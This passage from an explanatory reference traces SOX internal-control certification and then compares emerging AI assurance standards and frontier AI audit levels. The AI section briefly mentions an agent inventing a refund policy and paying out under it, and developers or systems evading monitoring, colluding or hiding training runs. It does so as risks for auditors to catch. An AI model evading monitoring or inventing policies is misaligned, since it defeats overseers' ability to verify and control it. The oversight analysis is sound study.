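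James DeLoach of the consulting firm Protiviti is blunter, writing in *A Farewell to Michael Oxley* that the framework "wasn't used widely" until section 404 made companies look for one. These are recollections and don't include a count of the companies that used the framework. But in June 2003, eleven years after the framework was published, the law firm Perkins Coie (2003) was still urging its clients to put a COSO framework in place as soon as possible, which suggests that many of them had not.

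Banks were the exception. After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991. Section 112 required banks with assets of $500 million or more to publish an annual management report on the effectiveness of their internal control over financial reporting, with an independent accountant's attestation. Regulators raised the threshold to $1 billion in 2005.

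Congress imposed this duty nine months before COSO published the framework. But the first reports covered financial years that began in 1993, so banks and their auditors had the framework in time. Two bankers' associations later told the SEC that bank regulators had adopted the auditing standards' definition of internal control, which by then was the COSO definition.

Auditors also had less to do before Sarbanes-Oxley. A banking consultant quoted by BankersOnline explained that a bank's auditor gave a conclusion only on management's assertions about the controls. Sarbanes-Oxley required the auditor to reach a conclusion on the controls themselves, which took more testing.

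### Did the banks' accounts improve?

Because smaller banks were exempt, researchers could test what the duty achieved. In *How does internal control regulation affect financial reporting?*, Altamuro and Beatty (2010) compared banks that had to report on their controls with two groups that did not: banks with less than $500 million in assets and non-US banks. They measured how each group's accounts changed from the seven years before the law to the seven years after. The comparison should cancel out changes that affected all the banks alike, such as a recovering economy.

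They looked mainly at the loan-loss provision, the amount a bank deducts from profit each year for loans it does not expect to recover. A bank that expects to lose $10 million but deducts $16 million in a good year has hidden $6 million of profit, which it can report in a bad year. Congress's auditors had complained in 1994 that banks held large extra reserves without analyzing likely losses to justify them.

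After the law, the affected banks' loan-loss provisions tracked their actual loan write-offs more closely than before, relative to unaffected banks. Their earnings became more persistent from year to year and predicted future cash flows better, and the banks were less likely to adjust their figures to show a small rise in profit. The improvements in provisions and earnings were larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth. This supports the idea that the banks' own controls made the difference, because outside auditors do most of their checking around the year end.

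The accounts also became less conservative. Extra reserves make a bank's reported profits less accurate, but they help it absorb losses. Altamuro and Beatty therefore concluded that whether the accounts improved depends on how one defines quality.

LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, questioned Altamuro and Beatty's interpretation that the control reports caused the changes. As HKUST (2010) summarises their argument, the law and its enforcement as a whole might have caused them. The objection is reasonable because the law also raised capital requirements and tied the price of deposit insurance to a bank's risk, as *Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking* points out. Small American banks faced those rules too, but regulators may have pressed large banks harder. Dahl and Jenson (2016), in *The Reach and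 Effectiveness of FDICIA*, also note criticism of the methods in these bank studies.

The bank evidence is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. It concerns the duty to report rather than the framework, since nobody compared banks that used COSO with banks that used something else. Banks also already had government examiners who visited regularly and could see their books, which most companies covered by section 404 did not.

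### Four tests and a ready candidate

Section 404 does not mention COSO. Steinberg suspects that Congress might have left the section out if the framework had not existed, because the old objection that there was no standard to measure controls against would still have applied. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and Congress was moving very fast in July 2002. The framework more clearly helped the SEC, which had to turn the section into rules.

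The SEC's four tests for a suitable framework closely follow the Institute's attestation standards, which already defined the kinds of criteria accountants could use when reporting on someone else's statement.

COSO easily passes the tests of completeness and relevance, since it covers far more than financial reporting. Whether it is free from bias is arguable. Accounting and finance bodies sponsored the framework, an audit firm wrote it, and audit firms would earn large fees from testing controls against it. But the firm had consulted widely, and the obvious alternatives also came from within the profession.

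Consistent measurement was the hardest test, and the SEC accepted that COSO met it without citing any trial in which different assessors judged the same company. The test required only "reasonably" consistent measurement, which left room for assessors to disagree. The framework made it likely that two assessors would examine the same five components, which no one could have promised in 1979, but it did not ensure that they would reach the same conclusion about the chief executive of the machine-tool company.

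### Seventeen principles

Small companies pressed for more detail because they found the framework hard to apply once they came under section 404. Some wanted a lighter version. Rittenberg and his colleagues decided that control was either effective or not, whatever the company's size, but that a small company could meet the same principles in simpler ways. They therefore spelled out the principles that the 1992 text had left implicit and listed the attributes an assessor should look for under each.

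COSO built its 2013 revision on that work. A public draft was open for comment until November 2012 (COSO, *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, 2012), and the final version came out in May 2013. The definition of internal control, the three categories of objectives and the five components survived almost unchanged, though the revision widened the reporting category beyond financial reports. COSO also set out 17 principles under the components: five for the control environment, four for risk assessment, three each for control activities and for information and communication, and two for monitoring. One of the risk assessment principles requires the organisation to consider the potential for fraud.

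The revision also tightened the test of effectiveness by requiring every relevant principle to be present and functioning and the five components to operate together. A major deficiency in one component means control cannot be judged effective, however strong the others are. The assessor who thought that good internal auditors made up for a bullying chief executive would now have to argue that his behaviour was not a major deficiency, which is a narrower question but still a matter of judgement.

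COSO published assessment templates and a set of examples alongside the revision, according to FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control*. IAS Plus' *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"* found that some companies still used the 1992 version for 2014, after consulting their directors and auditors, and advised every company to state which version it had used. David Landsittel, who chaired COSO during the revision, estimated in 2015 that about 99 per cent of the companies subject to section 404 used one of COSO's frameworks.

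## What happened when control reports were required before there was an agreed way to assess controls?

The COSO framework listed what an assessor should look at, but not how many invoices to test, how much evidence to keep or how to weigh one component against another. The SEC's section 404 rules, adopted in June 2003, also left these questions open. Companies and auditors worked out the method during the first round of reports and for about three years afterwards, and the work cost far more than predicted.

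According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2003), the SEC expected the control reports to cost $1.24 billion a year, or about $91,000 per company. The SEC's figures imply some 13,600 companies, each spending about 280 hours of staff time and $35,000 on outside professionals. The forecast covered management's assessment but not the auditor's fee for attesting to it. The SEC expected the officers' certifications to add about 117,000 hours a year across all companies, roughly a thirtieth of the staff time it allowed for the control reports.

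### Five months to learn a new audit

The PCAOB, barely a year old, had to write the standard for auditing internal control. Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2) was 180 pages long. The SEC approved it in June 2004, and it applied to larger companies for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

PCAOB staff had consulted the bank regulators, whose banks had published control reports for a decade, and had borrowed from a draft by the Institute's Auditing Standards Board. But the audit firms were used to arguing over drafts inside the Institute. The SEC Historical Society's *A Political Hotbed* reports that Laura Phillips, a deputy chief auditor at the PCAOB, thought the new procedure had cut out much of the debate about what the words meant. Questions came in immediately, and the staff published four sets of answers within six months.

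AS 2 required auditors to test controls over every significant account, follow at least one transaction of each major type from beginning to end, and judge how well management had carried out its own assessment. Managers had no comparable guidance, because the SEC had told them only that methods would vary. To find out how much testing was enough, many finance chiefs both read AS 2 and asked their auditors. At a public meeting in April 2005, companies complained to the SEC that their auditors were in effect running management's assessment.

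Auditors struggled as well. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, used heat maps to track which of its teams were falling behind. Some of the big firms dropped smaller clients because they were short of staff, and those clients went to smaller firms that were also understaffed.

Douglas Carmichael, then the PCAOB's chief auditor, later said that much of the detailed work was not needed to find material weaknesses. In November 2005, the PCAOB reported that too many auditors had worked from the "bottom up", examining low-level checks before they looked at the controls that senior managers exercised over the whole company. Arthur Andersen had collapsed in 2002 and the PCAOB had just begun inspecting audits, so auditors were probably more worried about having to explain too little testing to an inspector than about annoying a client with too much.

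### The first bills

Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs, surveyed companies before and after the first control reports. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the first-year results. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) and InvestmentNews' *Corporations spend less on Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cover later surveys.

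| FEI survey | Average cost of section 404 per company |
|---|---|
| Forecast in January 2004 | $1.93 million |
| Forecast in July 2004 | $3.14 million |
| Actual, first year | $4.36 million |
| Actual, 2005 | $3.8 million |
| Actual, 2007 | $1.7 million |

The first-year average of $4.36 million was 48 times the SEC's forecast of $91,000, but the two figures measure different things. The 217 companies surveyed had average revenues of $5 billion and were far larger than the typical company in the SEC's forecast. Their average also includes about $1.3 million in auditors' fees, which the forecast left out. FEI's own forecasts are a better guide to how badly people misjudged the cost. At the start of 2004, before the PCAOB had published the final AS 2, large companies expected to spend $1.93 million, and they spent more than twice that. The later fall in cost is also approximate, because the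 respondents changed from year to year.

Kayla Gillan, a member of the PCAOB's board, argued in 2006 that much of the first-year cost came from documenting controls for the first time and fixing old faults. She said neither companies nor their auditors had given internal control much priority, even though the 1977 Act had required it for more than 25 years. If she was right, part of the cost was for work companies should already have done. Gillan was defending her agency's standard, but the number of faults found supports her argument.

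Roughly one in six of the first companies to file audited control reports disclosed at least one material weakness. Executives had been certifying their disclosure controls since August 2002, but Weili Ge and Sarah McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found only 261 companies that disclosed one in a little over two years. The first season of audited reports produced several hundred. The comparison is rough, because the certification did not yet call for a full public assessment. Still, officers who certified without an agreed test, and without anyone checking their conclusions, mostly concluded that their controls were fine.

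### Starting at the top

Opposition grew through 2005 and 2006. At one public meeting, an executive from a company developing childhood vaccines accused AS 2 of "killing babies" by diverting money from research. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, understood that President Bush had told the agency's chairman to make fixing section 404 his highest priority. The PCAOB first tried extra guidance, then agreed in May 2006 to rewrite the standard. It adopted the replacement, Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), a year later.

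AS 5 has the auditor work from the top down:

1. The auditor starts with the financial statements as a whole and considers where a material error could arise.
2. The auditor then examines the controls that work across the company, such as the audit committee's oversight and the process for closing the books. If these are precise enough, they can reduce the testing needed lower down.
3. Next, the auditor identifies the accounts and notes that could be materially wrong, and how each might go wrong.
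4. Finally, the auditor tests only the controls that deal with those risks, and gathers more evidence where the risk is higher.

The machine-tool maker whose chief executive wanted to book January's sales in December earns $9 million. Suppose its auditor treats an error of $450,000 as material. If 30 branch offices each keep $2,000 in petty cash, a thief could take at most $60,000, so the auditor can leave petty cash alone. Booking the sales early would add $900,000 to profit, so the auditor should test the year-end invoices thoroughly and find out whether the chief executive can override the checks on them. An auditor who began with a list of the company's several hundred controls might have spent days on petty cash.

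Managers got their own guidance in the same year, four years after the SEC had told them to report. The SEC (2007) advised them to concentrate on the risk of a material misstatement and to match their evidence to that risk. Companies didn't have to follow the guidance, but one that did would satisfy the rule. The agency also wrote a definition of material weakness into its own rules. Under AS 2, a deficiency counted as a material weakness if there was "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected. The new test, a "reasonable possibility", sounds similar but was meant to stop auditors from looking for improbable errors. Auditors also stopped giving a separate opinion on management's assessment and reported only on the controls themselves.

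Participants disagreed about how much had changed. Charles Niemeier, a PCAOB board member, thought the core of the standard was the same and only the marketing was different. Sam Ranzilla of KPMG remembered the PCAOB complaining for three years that auditors did too little work and then, with AS 5, that they did too much.

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that a 2011 SEC staff study found a statistically significant fall in costs after AS 5. But FEI's cost figures had started to fall in 2005, when AS 2 was still in force. Companies had finished their first round of documentation, and auditors had learned which tests they could drop. AS 5 probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

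### Seven years of waiting

Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares avoided most of this. The SEC kept postponing their deadline, partly because it expected assessing controls to be harder for them and partly because it was still changing the assessment method.

| SEC decision | Management's first report, for years ending on or after | Auditor's first attestation, for years ending on or after |
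|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2007 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | already in force | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | already in force | 15 June 2010 |

In July 2010, just after the last date had passed, Congress permanently exempted these companies, about 60 per cent of reporting companies at the time, from attestation. They still had to publish management's own report. In 2012 Congress gave most newly public companies up to five years without attestation. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue under $100 million and estimated that each would save about $210,000 a year, according to Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller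 Reporting Companies* (2020).

The estimate has held up reasonably well. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change. That was a significant increase because the companies were fairly small. It would be about 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, but a negligible share for one with $5 billion.

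Exempt companies can still pay for an attestation if they think investors value it. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 per cent did so in 2024, which suggests that attestation isn't worth the price to a small company. But the SEC cautions that some of the benefit goes to people outside the company, such as investors who trust the market more when every company has an auditor checking its controls, and no single company has a reason to pay for that part.

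### What investors got for the money

The $75 million threshold let researchers measure the effect of section 404, because companies just above and just below it are similar. Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared them in 2004, when only the larger ones had to comply. Some companies had deliberately kept their share value under the threshold, so Iliev grouped companies by their share value in 2002, before the rules existed.

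The small companies that had to comply with section 404 paid much higher audit fees. They also reported more conservative earnings, with fewer of the optimistic adjustments that managers can make at their discretion. Compliance lowered their market value, so on balance it hurt their shareholders.

Iliev's design is strong for the companies it covers, but those are worth about $75 million, so the results can't show how section 404 affected a company as large as General Electric. Companies above that threshold had to begin management assessments and audits of controls at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. It also measured the first year of AS 2, when the method was most expensive, and part of the loss Iliev found may have come from the lack of an agreed method. Only a study of small companies that first complied under AS 5 could settle that, but Congress exempted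 them before most had to.

In *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002*, Ivy Zhang (2007) compared otherwise similar companies that got more or less extra time when the SEC announced a delay, depending on when their fiscal years ended. Among companies below the threshold, those with the longer delay gained 1.3 per cent in market value relative to those with the shorter one. There was no significant difference among larger companies, which fits the idea that the burden matters most to small ones.

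Other studies suggest that reported weaknesses reflect real problems. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies reporting control deficiencies had less reliable accruals, the estimates of income earned and costs incurred that have not yet turned into cash. Accruals improved at companies whose auditors confirmed that the problem had been fixed. Mei Feng, Chan Li and Sarah McVay (2009) found that companies with ineffective controls gave investors less accurate profit forecasts, which suggests that managers were relying on the same bad figures. Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis (2017), in *Internal control weaknesses and financial reporting fraud*, found that companies reporting material weaknesses were more likely to have fraud revealed later.

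A clean report is worth less when companies often fail to report weak controls. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the false accounts were still in use, and the proportion fell over time. Companies and their auditors often found the weakness only after finding the error, when a warning was of little use to investors who had already bought shares.

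Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies that did not fix weak controls lost more in later earnings than all the exempt companies had saved in audit fees. The estimate of lost earnings depends on predicting which companies had weaknesses they did not report, so it is less certain than the fee savings, which are easier to measure.

In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that the Act's direct costs had been substantial, had fallen over time and had burdened small companies most. Financial reporting seemed to have improved after 2002, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. Much else changed at about the same time, including the end of Andersen, the new inspections and audit committees' alarm over Enron, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of one section. Coates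 and Srinivasan called the research on the Act's overall benefit to society inconclusive, and no later work has clearly overturned that conclusion.

### The signature by itself

The officers' certifications relied on materiality, GAAP and other terms that were already old in 2002. They did not cause an upheaval like the one over section 404, and it is harder to tell whether they achieved anything.

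Most of the research concerns the sworn statements of August 2002, and the findings conflict on whether investors reacted to them. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movements in share prices or trading when executives certified. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that their shares rose by more than the market when their chief executives signed. Hirtle's explanation is that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they learn more from an executive's oath at a bank than at a manufacturer. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang et al., 2006) found gains among certifying companies more generally.

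These studies can detect only what surprised investors on a particular day. If investors already expected a company's officers to sign, its stock price would not move, however useful the oath was. Price changes also can't show whether the certificate deterred an executive from attempting fraud in 2005. So the lack of a reaction doesn't show that certification was useless, and the banks' gains don't show that it made their accounts more accurate.

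There is little record of criminal enforcement. Richard Scrushy, who founded and ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its results by about $2.7 billion. In November 2004, the judge refused his lawyers' request to strike down section 906 as too vague. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, two of them to certifying false reports, and some testified against him. The defence maintained that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005.

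In 2009 a civil judge, who needed less proof than a criminal jury, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. The judges in both cases could tell what the certificate meant. The criminal jury had to decide whether Scrushy knew the accounts were false, which his signature did not prove.

Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, left the company before the Act existed, so prosecutors used older laws against securities fraud and false filings. He received a 25-year sentence. In 2006, the federal appeals court in New York rejected his argument that the government had to prove the accounts violated GAAP. It relied on the Simon case and held that the government only had to prove he had intentionally and materially misled investors.

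The Ebbers case shows that the certificate may add little in a case of deliberate fraud, since the older laws already carried long sentences and did not depend on the details of GAAP. Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since Scrushy's acquittal, and usually alongside those older charges. The certificate may have more effect before it is signed, when it gives a nervous executive a reason to ask questions and subordinates a reason to answer them, but court records would not show that effect.

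### Canada leaves out the auditor

Canada's securities regulators also made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' reports. In 2005 they proposed requiring auditors to attest to internal control, but they dropped the proposal in March 2006, citing the delays and the continuing argument in the United States over how to apply section 404. Canadian managers assess their controls and disclose any material weakness, but no auditor has to check their assessment.

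Robert Pozen, a lecturer at MIT and former president of the fund manager Fidelity Investments, used Canada to test whether managers report honestly when nobody checks. *What Canada teaches us about internal controls* (Pozen, 2019) examined corrections Canadian companies made to their published accounts from 2009 to 2016, excluding very small companies and those also listed in the United States.

| Corrections to published accounts | Number | Company disclosed a material weakness |
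|---|---|---|
| All | 78 | 18 (23%) |
| Material to investors | 43 | 14 (33%) |

The energy company Orca Exploration cut its reported income by 30 per cent and still did not report a weakness in its internal controls. The car parts maker Martinrea corrected its accounts after a fraud by a division's controller, and it did not report a weakness either. Pozen concluded that managers cannot be relied on to report weaknesses without outside pressure.

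The figures show that Canadian companies often did not report control weaknesses, but Pozen gives no matching American figure. Rice and Weber's research suggests that the American figure might not be much better, even though many of the companies they studied had auditors who were supposed to check. An error also doesn't always mean that controls were weak, since even good controls give only reasonable assurance. The Canadian evidence makes a good case against trusting managers' reports when nobody checks them, but it is weaker evidence that auditors would have solved the problem.

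### The 2026 proposal

The United States may soon adopt something like the Canadian arrangement for most of its companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit auditor attestation to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of reporting. This would exempt about 1,600 companies, roughly 60 per cent of those now subject to the requirement. The companies still covered would account for about 93.5 per cent of the market's publicly held shares by value, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026). Management would still report on controls, and officers would still certify. Larger banks would still need auditor attestation under separate banking rules.

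The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. It admits that most of the research on attestation dates from the first years of section 404 and may not apply well today. Auditors now have to consider a client's controls in any audit, so dropping the attestation would probably save less money and give up less assurance than it would have in 2005.

Georgiev objects that the five-year condition would exempt some very large companies from attestation. GE Vernova, an energy business that General Electric spun off in 2024, has publicly held shares worth $144 billion and already gets an attestation. The proposal would exempt it until it had reported separately for five years, even though it spent decades inside a company with mature controls. This looks like a drafting flaw, and the SEC could fix it and keep the rest of the proposal.

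Audit firms have a financial reason to object to the rollback. They could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report cited in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). If all of that came from attestation, it would average about $250,000 per newly exempt company, close to the GAO's estimate. Commenters disagreed about both the $2 billion threshold and the five-year condition, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*.

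## What standards could an AI executive certify against today?

Investors and companies can argue over who needs an auditor's attestation because accountants have already agreed on what the auditor attests to. The head of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could not rely on a comparable agreement. Four things supported the signature of 2002:

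- criteria for judging a company's controls
- a method for examining those controls
- people qualified to do the examining
- a body that revises the rules and enforces them

The four-part comparison is original to this reference and is not an established test in accounting or AI research. Even accountants did not have all four parts in July 2002, because few auditors outside banking had ever examined controls for a public report and the PCAOB had not yet opened. AI safety should therefore be compared with an unfinished system.

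### Criteria a company can pass or fail

The easiest certificate to obtain is for ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It requires a company to run a management system for its AI, which includes writing a policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibility, choosing controls, auditing itself and correcting what it finds. Accredited certification firms can refuse a certificate because a procedure is missing or does not work, but not because a model is dangerous. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that the standard covers an organisation's management and not its individual systems. A certificate therefore does not show that a company complies with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

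The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), so a company cannot fail it, and NIST offers no certificate. It may still matter more than ISO 42001 in US courts. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect US courts to look to NIST because the courts already use its cybersecurity framework and rarely refer to ISO's equivalent. The paper suggests that courts and plaintiffs prefer free documents, especially from a US government body. It also predicts that certification would almost never settle a negligence case by itself, much as compliance with professional standards was persuasive but not conclusive in the Simon case.

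The documents also differ in how specific they are. Suppose a company's AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, invents a refund policy and pays customers under it. ISO 42001 requires only that the company define and document how it verifies its systems, and does not mention invented information. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI identifies the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI, a certification programme from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control for checking outputs. The AIUC-1 standard prescribes specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks each answer against its sources, and a company must also meet benchmarks in outside tests to be certified.

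The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes AIUC-1 and revises it quarterly. Trout and two co-authors on this comparison disclose that they work for AIUC. Their description of AIUC-1 as the strictest of the four on this point is plausible, but the standard covers only businesses that deploy agents and leaves out controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. The head of a frontier AI developer could use it to certify a customer-service product but not the model behind it.

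The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes much closer to what that executive would need. It applies to models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, by default those whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer that signs the code must:

1. write a framework for managing severe risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the AI;
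2. evaluate each covered model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff;
3. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model;
4. report its reasoning to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and report serious incidents afterwards.

The European Commission accepted the code in August 2025 as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Most of the large Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. A signatory can breach the code by skipping an evaluation or releasing a model that exceeds the signatory's own limits. But each signatory largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

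Some developers have also published their own frontier AI frameworks since 2023. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before it releases a model with that capability. An outsider can check specific commitments like these, as with SolarWinds' statement about its passwords. An executive who certified compliance would be vouching that the company had kept its commitments, which has some value, but the company wrote the standard and can change it.

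In 2003 the SEC set tests for control frameworks, and a developer's own framework fails the one for due process. AIUC-1 is weak on freedom from bias, because AIUC also accredits the auditors and arranges insurance for the companies they certify. ISO 42001 went through due process, but it covers every kind of machine learning, including the recommendation systems of the 2010s, and leaves out most of what makes a frontier model dangerous. The EU code does best, since independent experts drafted it after wide consultation. Its weak point is consistent measurement, which was also the hardest test for COSO.

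### Europe's unfinished standards

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the EU formally turns a technical standard into one that a company can safely rely on. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that support particular articles of a law. A joint committee of national delegations drafts them. An annex to each standard matches its requirements to the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. After a public enquiry and a vote, the Commission can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming the company meets the matching legal requirements.

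The SEC's backing for the FASB in 1973 worked similarly. But the FASB took over a large body of existing rules, while the European committee had to write most of its standards from scratch.

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. A year later, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that only one of the seven main drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management, had completed its public enquiry, in January 2026. The other six were still confidential working drafts, covering risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness, and a group of topics including logging and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC were trying to finish by the end of 2026. To save time, they planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote.

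A frontier executive would have little to certify against even if the full set were finished. The standards support the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A developer would need them to sell a recruitment tool, but general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which are the basis for the code of practice. prEN 18286, like ISO 42001, covers how a provider manages its work. Most of the technical substance is in the drafts that were still confidential.

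Autischer and colleagues tried to certify a system before the European standards were ready. They chose the software in an art installation that changes a film's course according to the viewer's facial expressions, because the EU AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk. They used a catalogue of criteria that the German research organisation Fraunhofer had written before the Act was final. An earlier attempt had found that the available data was too limited to show whether the software worked equally well for people of different races and ages. The team rebuilt the software, used better data, ran more tests and judged that the new version met the criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions.

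The exercise improved the software, but the assessors concluded that it could not establish legal compliance. It also covered a small system that they had rebuilt themselves. Their technical tests did reveal inconsistent performance that a check of the documents could have missed, much as Price Waterhouse's paper checks missed the fraud at McKesson & Robbins.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor examining a frontier AI developer would have no equivalent of the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal control. The nearest thing to an official method is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, including auditor competence and how to set the length of an audit. This makes ISO 42001 certificates more consistent but doesn't expand what they cover.

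*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a method for auditing frontier developers. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and some co-authors work for organisations that already test models and would presumably get some of the resulting work. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. The table paraphrases the paper's examples.

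| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, through its ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Now |
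| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access to several systems, internal records and staff | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, decisions and relevant staff | "We can see every major training run, and records of computer use show no large hidden ones" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
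| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident hardware records | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them" | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for reaching both levels depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. The lower levels would cost a large developer less than many public companies spent complying with section 404 in its first year.

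The assurance levels that are feasible now would not stop someone determined to lie. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the sampled areas are representative. Philip Musica could have passed an audit based on those assumptions. An AI audit that gave as much assurance about fraud as an ordinary financial audit would probably fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3.

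Auditors can also check the wrong thing. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot in March and finds it well controlled. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers are using a more capable model with wider access to the company's computers. In April the developer lets the chatbot send emails. The March finding was accurate, but it never applied to the internal model and no longer describes the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. They also describe safe components that become unsafe in combination, and a well-protected public product whose developer leaves the model's files easy to steal. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. The Institute's auditing committee took a similar position in the 1940s, when it refused to let auditors give an opinion on a company after looking only at its head office.

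The second mistake is harder for a certification duty to deal with. Management reports on internal control as of the last day of the financial year, and investors rely on that report for months. Brundage and colleagues think an AI audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically if one changes. They would review governance once or twice a year, re-examine a company after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the systems that change fastest. Under that arrangement, an executive who signed an annual statement in March might have to withdraw it in April.

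### Accountants and insurers

Accountants' attestation standards are general enough to cover a statement about AI, if suitable criteria exist. Accountants also write SOC reports, for which they describe and test the controls of companies that provide services such as data storage to other businesses. According to the Journal of Accountancy, EY has been updating these reports and other services to cover AI systems. Auditors who use outside AI frameworks have to supplement those frameworks. How much error the auditors can tolerate depends on what the system is for.

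The Institute and its Canadian counterpart published a joint paper on accountants' role in AI assurance in July 2025, according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). The Institute also has a joint offering with AIUC, which links the profession that audits financial statements to a certifier of AI agents. Schellman, a CPA firm that describes itself as the first accredited ISO 42001 certifier in the United States, became the first auditor for AIUC-1. Since June 2026, companies have been able to display AIUC-1 certificates on the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry.

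KPMG has had one of its AI systems certified against AIUC-1 and is joining the group of security executives who help shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder said this could lead to "a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG later audits other companies against AIUC-1, it will be a certificate holder, an adviser on the standard and an examiner at once. Peer review had a similar weakness because accounting firms examined one another.

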